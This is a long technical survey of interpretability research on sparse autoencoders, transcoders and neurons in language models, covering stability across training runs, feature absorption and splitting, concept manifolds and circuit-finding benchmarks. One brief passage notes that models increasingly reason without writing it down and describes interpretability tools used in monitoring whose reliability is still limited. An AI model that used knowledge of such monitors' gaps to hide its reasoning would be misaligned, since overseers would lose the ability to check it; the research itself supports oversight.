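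When the dictionary is known and at most k features are active at once, the feature values for an activation vector are unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. This means that no direction in the set is a combination of the others. If two different sets of feature values gave the same activation vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions, with nonzero coefficients, that adds up to zero. Linear independence rules this out.

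Under the same condition, the dictionary is also unique, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the data are rich enough. One version of the theorem requires every possible set of k features to occur together in more than k examples, with no noise or special relations among the values. For 16,384 directions with 64 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ such sets, so no dataset could contain them all. Later versions require far fewer combinations.

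Linear independence of every 2k directions is impractical to check at this size, but it always holds if the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring the sign, is below

1 / (2k − 1)

For k = 64, the limit is about 0.008. In the smallest GPT-2 model, whose residual stream has 768 axes, any set of 16,384 directions contains a pair with a cosine of at least 0.035. Even for the best possible dictionary of this size, the bound therefore guarantees a unique solution only up to 14 active features. This is a worst-case bound, and most activation vectors may have a unique solution with many more active features. Sparsity could therefore make feature directions unique, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it does so at the sizes researchers use.

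### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Finding the best sparse values for an activation vector usually takes a search. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with one layer of arithmetic:

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

a′ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation vector a by a matrix E and adds a constant to each result. After the ReLU, many entries of the resulting list z are zero. The decoder then multiplies z by a matrix D and adds another constant, which gives the reconstruction a′. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of constants to reduce

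L = |a − a′|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where the first term is the squared error and the second is a penalty that favours sparse values.

Each entry of z has a row of E as its detecting direction and a column of D as its writing direction. Researchers usually call the column the learned direction. They keep the columns at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values in z and lengthening the columns to compensate. The ReLU acts on each entry of z separately, so the entries are neurons in the strict sense, and the SAE can have enough of them to give each feature its own neuron.

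*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes several SAE variants. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Some entries stop firing during training. Researchers can revive them by adding a loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the active entries miss.

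Take a tiny SAE for a layer with two dimensions. Its three learned directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and its encoder uses the same three directions. The encoder adds −0.2 to each projection, the decoder's constants are zero, and λ is 0.4. If only the first feature is active, with the value 2, the SAE does the following:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation vector | (2, 0) |
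| Projections on the three encoder directions | 2, −1, −1 |
| After adding −0.2 | 1.8, −1.2, −1.2 |
| After the ReLU | 1.8, 0, 0 |
| Reconstruction, 1.8 × (1, 0) | (1.8, 0) |
| Squared error | 0.04 |
| Penalty, 0.4 × 1.8 | 0.72 |

The SAE identifies the right feature but slightly underestimates its value. The exact value would give a loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, more than the total of 0.76 here, so the penalty on the size of the values leads to an underestimate. A TopK SAE has no such penalty.

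If the second feature is also active, with the value 1, the activation vector is (1.5, 0.87) and its projections are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Applying the constant and the ReLU gives 1.3, 0 and 0, so the SAE misses the second feature. A search would have found the values 2 and 1, which rebuild the vector exactly. Other encoder weights could get this pair right, but no set of weights followed by a ReLU could get every pair in this layer right. An SAE can therefore learn the correct directions and still give the wrong answer about which features are active.

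### Splitting neuron weights without running the model

Training an SAE requires many activation vectors. Gerasimov's team trained each of theirs on a billion tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that needs no activation vectors because it splits the weights of one neuron at a time.

An MLP neuron writes to the residual stream along a weight vector w. Multiplying w by the matrix that a language model uses to turn its final residual stream into token scores gives one number for each token, which shows whether the neuron makes that token more or less likely. The numbers have a high kurtosis if the neuron strongly promotes a few related tokens and hardly affects the others. Avrahamy and colleagues measured this kurtosis for neurons that earlier researchers had matched to single concepts. The median such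 neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE looks for a vector v, as long as w, that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first part rewards vectors that promote a narrow set of tokens, and the second keeps v close to the neuron's own weights. The method searches by reflecting w in a plane that it adjusts step by step, which can produce any vector of the same length. After finding one vector, it masks the tokens with extreme scores and starts again, so that it doesn't find the same vector twice. In the experiments it did this 50 times for each weight vector. The same procedure works on the weights a neuron uses to read the residual stream.

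The test used a language model to describe each vector found in a neuron's reading weights, then to write some texts that fitted the description and some that did not. A vector passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. Between 46 and 71 percent passed, depending on the layer and model, compared with 33 to 49 percent for the SAE directions closest to the same weights. The comparison somewhat favours ROTATE, because those SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to split neurons.

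Like ICA, ROTATE favors directions whose values are distributed far from a bell curve, but it measures those values over the tokens in the vocabulary instead of over a set of inputs. A standard ICA algorithm run on the same weights did no better than chance, so high kurtosis is not enough by itself. The 50 vectors don't show that a neuron has 50 functions, because the masking forces every round to return something new. A feature without characteristic tokens, such as a token's position in the text, would probably be hard to find this way.

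### Whether two SAEs find the same directions

Avrahamy's team reports that ROTATE finds the same vectors from different random starting points. An SAE also starts from random weights. If the data determined the feature directions, two runs should find the same ones, though possibly in a different order. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gave early support for this, reporting from two seeds that SAE training was robust to a change of random seed.

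Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of larger TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other so that the average cosine similarity between partners was as high as possible, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

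By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 entries, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding entries reduced it.

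Many of the entries found in only one of the two SAEs were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could identify the passages that activated it well. The entry matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses features that another training run would have found, and a researcher who has only that SAE can't tell which features are missing.

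Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each decoder direction, they counted how many of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75 percent of runs, but most reappeared almost always and a smaller group almost never did. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the two studies used different models.

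| SAE type | Active directions per token | Variance explained | Directions in at least 95% of other runs | Directions in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but rebuilds the activation vectors less well. This helps explain the optimistic early reports, which came from small ReLU SAEs. More training does not remove the instability. In the main TopK setting, the share of directions that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

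The unstable directions matter less than the stable ones. They fire on about 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concern fragments of words. The team removed four times as many unstable directions as stable ones to allow for the difference in firing rates, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

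Checking whether directions are stable across SAE training runs can also catch problems that descriptions miss. When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any directions were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the directions could still score highly. A sensible description is therefore weak evidence that a direction belongs to the network rather than to one run of the SAE.

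### Why some directions change from run to run

The unstable directions differ between runs, but they occupy much the same region of activation space. This suggests that the SAEs find structure in the same place but divide it into directions differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability in an artificial layer with 32 dimensions and 100 features. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the directions in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This is expected from the uniqueness condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The experiment shows that crowding directions into a plane is enough to cause instability, but the team acknowledges that it doesn't prove all unstable directions in real models have this cause.

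Their remedy is to pool directions from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from the ones that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE rebuilt the activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable directions. But the further training also made some of the chosen directions less stable, which suggests that the unstable ones are of some use. Other groups have tied learned directions to points in the data, or put the entries in a fixed order so that the first few alone must give a reasonable reconstruction. These methods make runs agree more, but agreement alone can't show that the network uses those directions, since two SAEs can share a bias.

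### Splitting and absorption

The number of entries also affects what an SAE finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a direction for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that a larger SAE split into three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Splitting can be harmless if we want finer categories, but it leaves the number of features unclear.

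Absorption is a bigger problem. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE with one direction for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general direction may fail to fire on "lion".

This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when the values add up to less. Suppose the activation vector for "lion" is (1, 1), where the first axis stands for starting with L and the second for everything else about lions. Two directions along the axes rebuild it with values of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. A single "lion" direction at (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it equally well with a value of 1.41. Training therefore favours a "lion" direction that includes the first letter, and the general direction stays inactive for "lion". Someone who used the general direction to detect words starting with L would miss some of them, with no visible pattern.

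The same arithmetic can make an SAE merge features that have no such relation. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six entries can learn one entry for each colour and each shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine entries can learn one for each combination of colour and shape, and needs only one. The nine-entry SAE is sparser, but it has no separate direction for blue.

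### Whether some size is the right one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set. The team argues that changing the size doesn't help, because small SAEs are incomplete and large ones are not atomic.

One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to move entries into it from a larger SAE. In a test using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries, trained on one layer of GPT-2, entries whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every entry in the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, so they carried information it had missed. Entries with a higher similarity usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Removing the smaller SAE's near-duplicates when adding these entries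 fixed this. Larger SAEs therefore contain both new features and new versions of old ones.

To test whether the entries were atomic, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE broke down a direction for Einstein into directions including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the meta-SAE's directions resembled entries in smaller SAEs, as we would expect if large SAEs combine features to reduce the penalty.

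For the sizes tested, the evidence that SAEs are incomplete is hard to dispute, but the evidence that their directions aren't atomic is weaker. A network could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with "scientist" because the two often matter in the same contexts, and a meta-SAE would still find the overlap. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so there is no more reason to consider its pieces atomic than the original directions. Leask and colleagues leave open the possibility of canonical units, and recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise treat an SAE as one useful way to divide activation space. This is sensible advice for detecting a known concept, but it gives up on the original aim of listing the network's features.

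### Features that need several dimensions

The methods so far assume that each feature has a single direction, which is doubtful for the orientation of a curve and for the days of the week. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a cluster of SAE directions in GPT-2 forms a cycle when it rebuilds the activation vectors for weekday names.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved shapes, which they call manifolds, for ages, temperatures, years and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation vector from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The shapes therefore affect what the model does and are not just a by-product of how researchers plot them.

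An SAE could represent such a shape well if the same small group of directions spanned it and was active at every point. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this happens for an idealised decoder when the reconstruction is accurate, k dictionary directions exactly span the k-dimensional space containing the shape, and no two dictionary directions have a cosine above 1/(2k − 1).

The sparsity penalty has the opposite effect, as the tiny SAE shows. Suppose a feature moves activation vectors around a circle of radius 1. At (1, 0), the SAE needs only its first direction, with the value 1. At (0.5, 0.87), halfway between the first two directions, it needs both with the value 1, so the values add up to 2. A fourth direction at that point would bring the total back to 1. Each added direction lowers the penalty for some points on the circle, so the SAE tends to cover the circle with many directions that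 each detect a small part of it. Two runs can place these directions at different points and rebuild the circle equally well, which is another possible reason why directions change with the random seed.

In Llama, the learned directions were a mixture of the two solutions. Rebuilding a concept took many more directions than its shape had dimensions, and several directions covered the same stretch of the shape. Among the directions for calendar years, some fired once every ten years, following the last digit, while others marked the decade. A researcher who studied only one of these directions would see only a fragment of the feature. Adding that direction to an activation vector would also tend to push the vector off the curve instead of along it, which may explain some failures of steering.

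One remedy is to look for groups of directions after training. Grouping them by angle works poorly, because neighbouring detectors on a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues estimated whether each pair of directions fires together, or separately, more often than their connections to other directions would explain. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, along with an unexpected group for measurement error in scientific text. The team calls the approach a workaround, because directions that serve several concepts blur the groups. The method that Fel's team used for curves builds the groups into training, which seems to suit the problem better, but researchers still have to choose the maximum group size.

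### Animals and attributes

A further difficulty remains even if every feature has a single direction. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which a language model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some parts of the model use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others use the size direction to determine whether something fits through a door.

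The model uses all 1,050 directions as features, but adding up an activation's projections onto all of them doesn't give back the activation. In a version with two attributes, let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.8, 0.6). When the model represents a bear, projection gives 0.8 for size, 0.6 for furriness and 1 for "bear". Adding up all three contributions gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual activation vector. An SAE therefore has to use either the attributes or the animals, and the parts of the model that use the other set become hard to describe. A simple fact about elephants takes up to fifty connections to describe in terms of attributes, and reading off size takes up to a thousand in terms of animals.

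Arguably, the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is just a name for one combination of them, as "blue square" was, since the model in this example can't represent an elephant apart from its usual attributes. But the lookup of elephant facts depends on that one combination, and a description that leaves it out makes a simple computation look complicated. The example is hypothetical, and it is unclear how often trained networks work this way. If they often do, researchers would do better to start from the weights and ask which directions each computation reads and writes, instead of looking for one dictionary for the whole layer.

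### Giving up on a complete list

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose networks fully into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the need to catch and investigate misbehaviour has become more urgent, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams had invested heavily in SAEs, so their change of course is some evidence that full decomposition is hard, though it doesn't prove that it is impossible.

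*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses text instead of a fixed dictionary of directions. One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation vector into a text description, and a second copy learns to turn the description back into an activation vector. The text can describe a point on a circle or an unusually small elephant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not accurate text, so the descriptions need independent checks. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

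In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers don't need a second model to separate the features in the first, and proposes going back to the network's own neurons.

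## Do learned directions describe a network better than its neurons?

Cammarata's proposal goes against common practice. Since 2023, many researchers who study language models have worked with directions learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons, because early comparisons found these directions much easier to interpret. Learned directions have done less well in later studies, which measured how much neurons and learned directions affect a model's output and how useful learned directions are for practical tasks.

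### Ratings of neurons and learned directions

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made the most influential early comparison of learned directions and neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained an SAE with 4,096 entries on its MLP activations. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text.

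One of the researchers then rated neurons and learned directions without knowing which were which. To avoid relying only on the examples with the strongest activations, he split each activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored examples from each interval separately. A high score required a specific explanation that fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the neuron or direction made more likely. He scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and directions. The median score was 12 for learned directions, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score for neurons was 0, which means he could not even guess what the neuron represented.

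The team also had the language model Claude write explanations of neurons and learned directions and use them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were better for the directions. Claude then used the same explanations to judge whether a neuron or direction made a given token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for directions and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent. This is good evidence that the directions matter to the network, because the SAE's training used only activations, not their effects on the output.

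An SAE could score well by finding the model's few interpretable neurons, so the team checked some directions individually. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the direction was active. The neuron that correlated best with this direction responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic script was a small part, so someone who studied only neurons would not have found the feature.

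This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It relied on one human rater, and a layer with only 512 neurons for all of language is probably close to the worst case for neurons. The learned directions also left out part of what the layer does. When the team replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept only 79 percent of the loss reduction the MLP provides.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model now several generations old. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Because every earlier MLP adds to the residual stream, an SAE could simply recover neurons from earlier layers. To test this, they took a random sample of directions from an SAE with about a million entries and correlated each one with every neuron in the preceding layers.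 For 82 percent of the sampled directions, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

A direction can be closely related to a neuron even if their correlation is low. Suppose a direction is active on a fraction f of the occasions when a neuron is active, and never otherwise. If both are rare and are simply on or off, their correlation is about √f, so a direction active on 9 percent of those occasions has a correlation of only 0.3. Some of the 82 percent could therefore be parts of a mixed neuron's activity. The team compared some directions with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning, but a direction that matches such a small part of a neuron's activity could also look unrelated to it.

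Templeton's team also compared 100 random directions with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the directions. In a separate test, explanations of directions also fitted the text that activated them better than explanations of neurons in the previous layer did. Because these results are averages, a minority of neurons could still be clear. The finding about typical neurons agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on the whole range of activations.

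### Back to InceptionV1

The two comparisons so far used networks whose neurons nobody had studied closely. Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1, where researchers already knew what many neurons do. The SAE recovered known curve neurons and filled gaps between them. It also split a double-curve neuron into single curves, but left a weaker double-curve remainder.

Gorton suspected that the remainder was an SAE error, and trained two more SAEs with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty grew, the highest activation fell for the remainder and rose for the two single-curve directions. This fits the idea that the neuron stores two separate curve features, but it isn't conclusive, because a larger penalty can also suppress a real feature that contributes little to the reconstruction.

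Other neurons split in similar ways. The earlier survey could not classify one neuron, which split into directions for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Another, which detected boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

Gorton believes these examples are typical but did not test this systematically. They show that an SAE can find features that are hard to see in individual neurons, even in a layer with some neurons that are unusually easy to interpret. We can't tell from them how often this happens, or how many neurons an SAE would split unnecessarily.

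### Tests on practical tasks

If SAE directions are a model's real features, they should help with tasks such as detecting a concept in text or steering the model towards it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from automatic descriptions of SAE directions. Methods that needed labelled examples got 144 for each concept.

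For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For detection, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
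| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of means, which takes almost no computation, beat SAE directions at both detecting concepts and steering. The SAE's poor detection score was largely due to bad descriptions. Choosing the direction with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts almost perfectly, but steered worse than the SAE. We would expect these results if the best direction for detecting a feature differs from the direction along which the feature moves activations.

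In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that SAEs are better than these results suggest. They labelled directions using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the directions that best matched a tag. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these directions came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the sites, though prompting was still better.

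Their test was also easier in some ways. They started from directions that matched a tag well, whereas a user typically starts from a concept and needs a direction for it. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and prompting also did better on the tags than on those concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler. The results show that SAE directions with good labels can steer a model fairly well, but they don't show that an SAE has a good direction for every concept someone might want.

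In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on detection. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the two picks on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

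The team expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or unbalanced, but found no improvement on average in those cases either. An SAE probe did worse than logistic regression in a direct comparison with wrong labels or unfamiliar test data. In one task, an SAE direction detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The direction was described as "mentions of living rooms", but it responded mainly to the English phrase.

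An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each direction's highest activation across a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 tasks, and their SAE probes won 19.6 percent of the time against baselines that used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learned which tokens to use, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 percent. Comparing SAEs with weak baselines can therefore make them look more useful than they are.

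These results are stronger evidence against the usefulness of SAEs than against their accuracy as descriptions of a network. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of a model's features might help only slightly with such tasks. A method that uses labelled examples also has an advantage when the task is to find one known concept. The main reason for training an SAE is to find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which the difference of means can't do.

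Neither AxBench nor Kantamneni's team tested neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the 113 tasks to neurons, keeping only the strongest activations on each token. Neurons did at least as well as transcoder directions in all eight comparisons. But the two-word phrases showed that a neuron can get a high probing score for a feature and still respond most strongly to something else.

### Circuits made of neurons

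A circuit is the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour. Earlier researchers needed many more neurons than SAE directions to build one. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison used the wrong layer. The earlier researchers treated the axes of the MLP outputs as neurons, but those outputs have no privileged basis. Arora's team used the MLP activations instead.

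The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", while "The athletes that the managers like" needs "do". The team used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences per pattern for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. The measure m is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one.

To test a circuit, they set the activations of everything outside it to their averages and measured m again. They then did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest intact. This gives two scores:

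faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m(circuit) is the result when only the circuit keeps its real activations, m(rest) is the result when only the other parts do, and m(none) is the result when every part has its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

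Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything averaged, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for the rest. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If the rest alone also gave 4.6, faithfulness would still be 0.9, but completeness would rise to 0.9, which would mean the model has a second way of choosing the verb that the circuit leaves out.

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so the team estimated each neuron's influence as

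(a − a′) × slope

where a is its activation on a sentence, a′ is its activation on the paired sentence, and the slope is how quickly m changes with the activation. In a nonlinear network, the slope at a single point can be misleading. A standard method called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between a′ and a. With this method, neurons already had their hundredfold advantage over MLP outputs, but their circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

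A newer method, RelP, closed this gap. It calculates the slopes as if the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation steps and part of each activation function were fixed at their values for that sentence. The calculation is then close to linear and needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten. RelP produced the circuits of about 200 neurons, which were nearly perfect on both scores and about as small as SAE circuits. The final tests used the original model, so RelP's approximations affected which neurons the team chose but not the scoring.

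Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own values. Circuit size doesn't reflect this advantage. An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so the SAE circuits in these tests could include the error as an additional part, which nobody knows how to interpret.

Two hundred neurons are still a lot for a person to interpret, and the connections between them are even harder. When Arora's team looked for which connections mattered among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80 percent faithfulness.

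### From Dallas to Austin

Arora's team also traced a two-step reasoning task, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Anthropic researchers had used cross-layer transcoders, whose directions can write to several layers, to find parts for both steps in a Claude model.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora's team found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups matched those from the Claude model.

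They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For all of the six groups except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

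The steering results are better evidence than the tidy groups, because the team chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions. The other 234 may be much harder to describe, and the team manually excluded 12 neurons from its circuits. The example still shows that researchers can find readable intermediate steps without first training an SAE or a transcoder.

### Neurons inside transcoders

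Learned directions and neurons also overlap more than the 2024 comparison suggested. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that directions matching single neurons dominate a transcoder's activity in late layers, then examined what the remaining directions contribute.

In one test, researchers kept only an MLP's most active neurons on each token. This worked badly at first, but after they trained a single matrix to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with a transcoder. The transcoder still reproduced the MLP's output much more accurately, so part of what it learns seems to have little effect on the predictions. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction matrix was trained partly to match the model's predictions, while a transcoder is normally trained only to match the MLP's output.

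In another test, they trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting weights and counted the directions that appeared in both.

| Directions in each transcoder | Found in both runs | Found in both and matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| About 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| About 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Paulo and Belrose found that many SAE directions change from run to run. In these transcoders, about half or more of the directions that reappear are close copies of neurons. Making the transcoders about 30 times larger increased the number of shared directions to only slightly more than double.

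Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether transcoders respond to small changes in their input the way the MLP does. For a given input, the Jacobian matrix lists how much each output number would change in response to a small change in each input number. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Using only the directions that matched neurons gave about the same similarity, while using only the other directions gave about 0.05.

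This suggests that the other directions help to reproduce the MLP's output without following how the MLP computes it. But the share of directions that match neurons also depends on how training starts, so it isn't just a property of the model. When the researchers started a transcoder's detecting directions near those of neurons, 92 percent ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron, compared with 11 percent after a random start. The reconstruction was about equally good in both cases.

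In some cases, transcoder directions were clearer than neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. Some transcoder directions combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate real mixtures.

### A short list of neurons or a clear meaning for each

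The circuit results and the ratings of individual neurons are compatible because they measure different things. A neuron might fire on both plural subjects and lists of chemicals. In a test on sentences about athletes and managers, it would act as a plural detector, and ablating it would disrupt the choice of verb, so it would belong in the circuit for agreement. A rater who sampled its activations from ordinary text would find both plural subjects and lists of chemicals, and would give it a low score.

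A short list of causal neurons shows where a behaviour comes from on a particular set of inputs, but not what each neuron does on other inputs. This matters for changing the model. If a neuron responds to both grammar and chemistry, removing it to alter the model's grammar would also affect how the model handles chemistry. To explain a single answer, it may be enough to know what the neuron was responding to at the time.

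How distinctive a neuron is also depends on how strongly it activates. At its strongest activations, a neuron is about as distinctive as a transcoder direction. These activations were enough to preserve most of the model's predictions once Shabalin and Piotrowski had added the correction matrix. So a neuron can respond to a mix of features over its whole range but be fairly clear on the inputs where it has the most influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test weak activations or patterns spread over several tokens, which they suspect could be just as interpretable.

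Learned directions can also help separate a neuron's different uses. In the "red" example, the times when a neuron and a transcoder direction for red were both active formed a separate cluster from the neuron's other activity. A researcher could use neurons to find what caused an answer, then use learned directions to work out which of a neuron's meanings was involved.

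## Can networks be trained so that neurons line up with features?

If every neuron represented one feature, researchers would not need to search for directions or work out which of several features a neuron is responding to. Several groups have tried to train such networks by changing the loss, the activation function, the weights or the architecture.

### A penalty on activations

The simplest change is to add the penalty λ Σ|hᵢ| to the loss, where hᵢ is the value of hidden neuron i. In toy networks with known features, this alone removes superposition. The penalty favours alignment because a feature with the value 1 adds λ to the loss if it lies on a single neuron, but 1.41λ if its direction is halfway between two neurons. The penalty also makes the network drop features whose importance is below about λ, because storing a feature with the value 1 adds about λ to the loss each time it occurs,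 while leaving it out adds an amount equal to its importance.

Superposition lowers the loss by letting a network represent more rare features, so a network without it has a higher loss than an unpenalised network of the same size. A very weak penalty on superposition should barely raise the loss, because small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss near its minimum, but it would also remove little superposition.

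### Similar loss, different neurons

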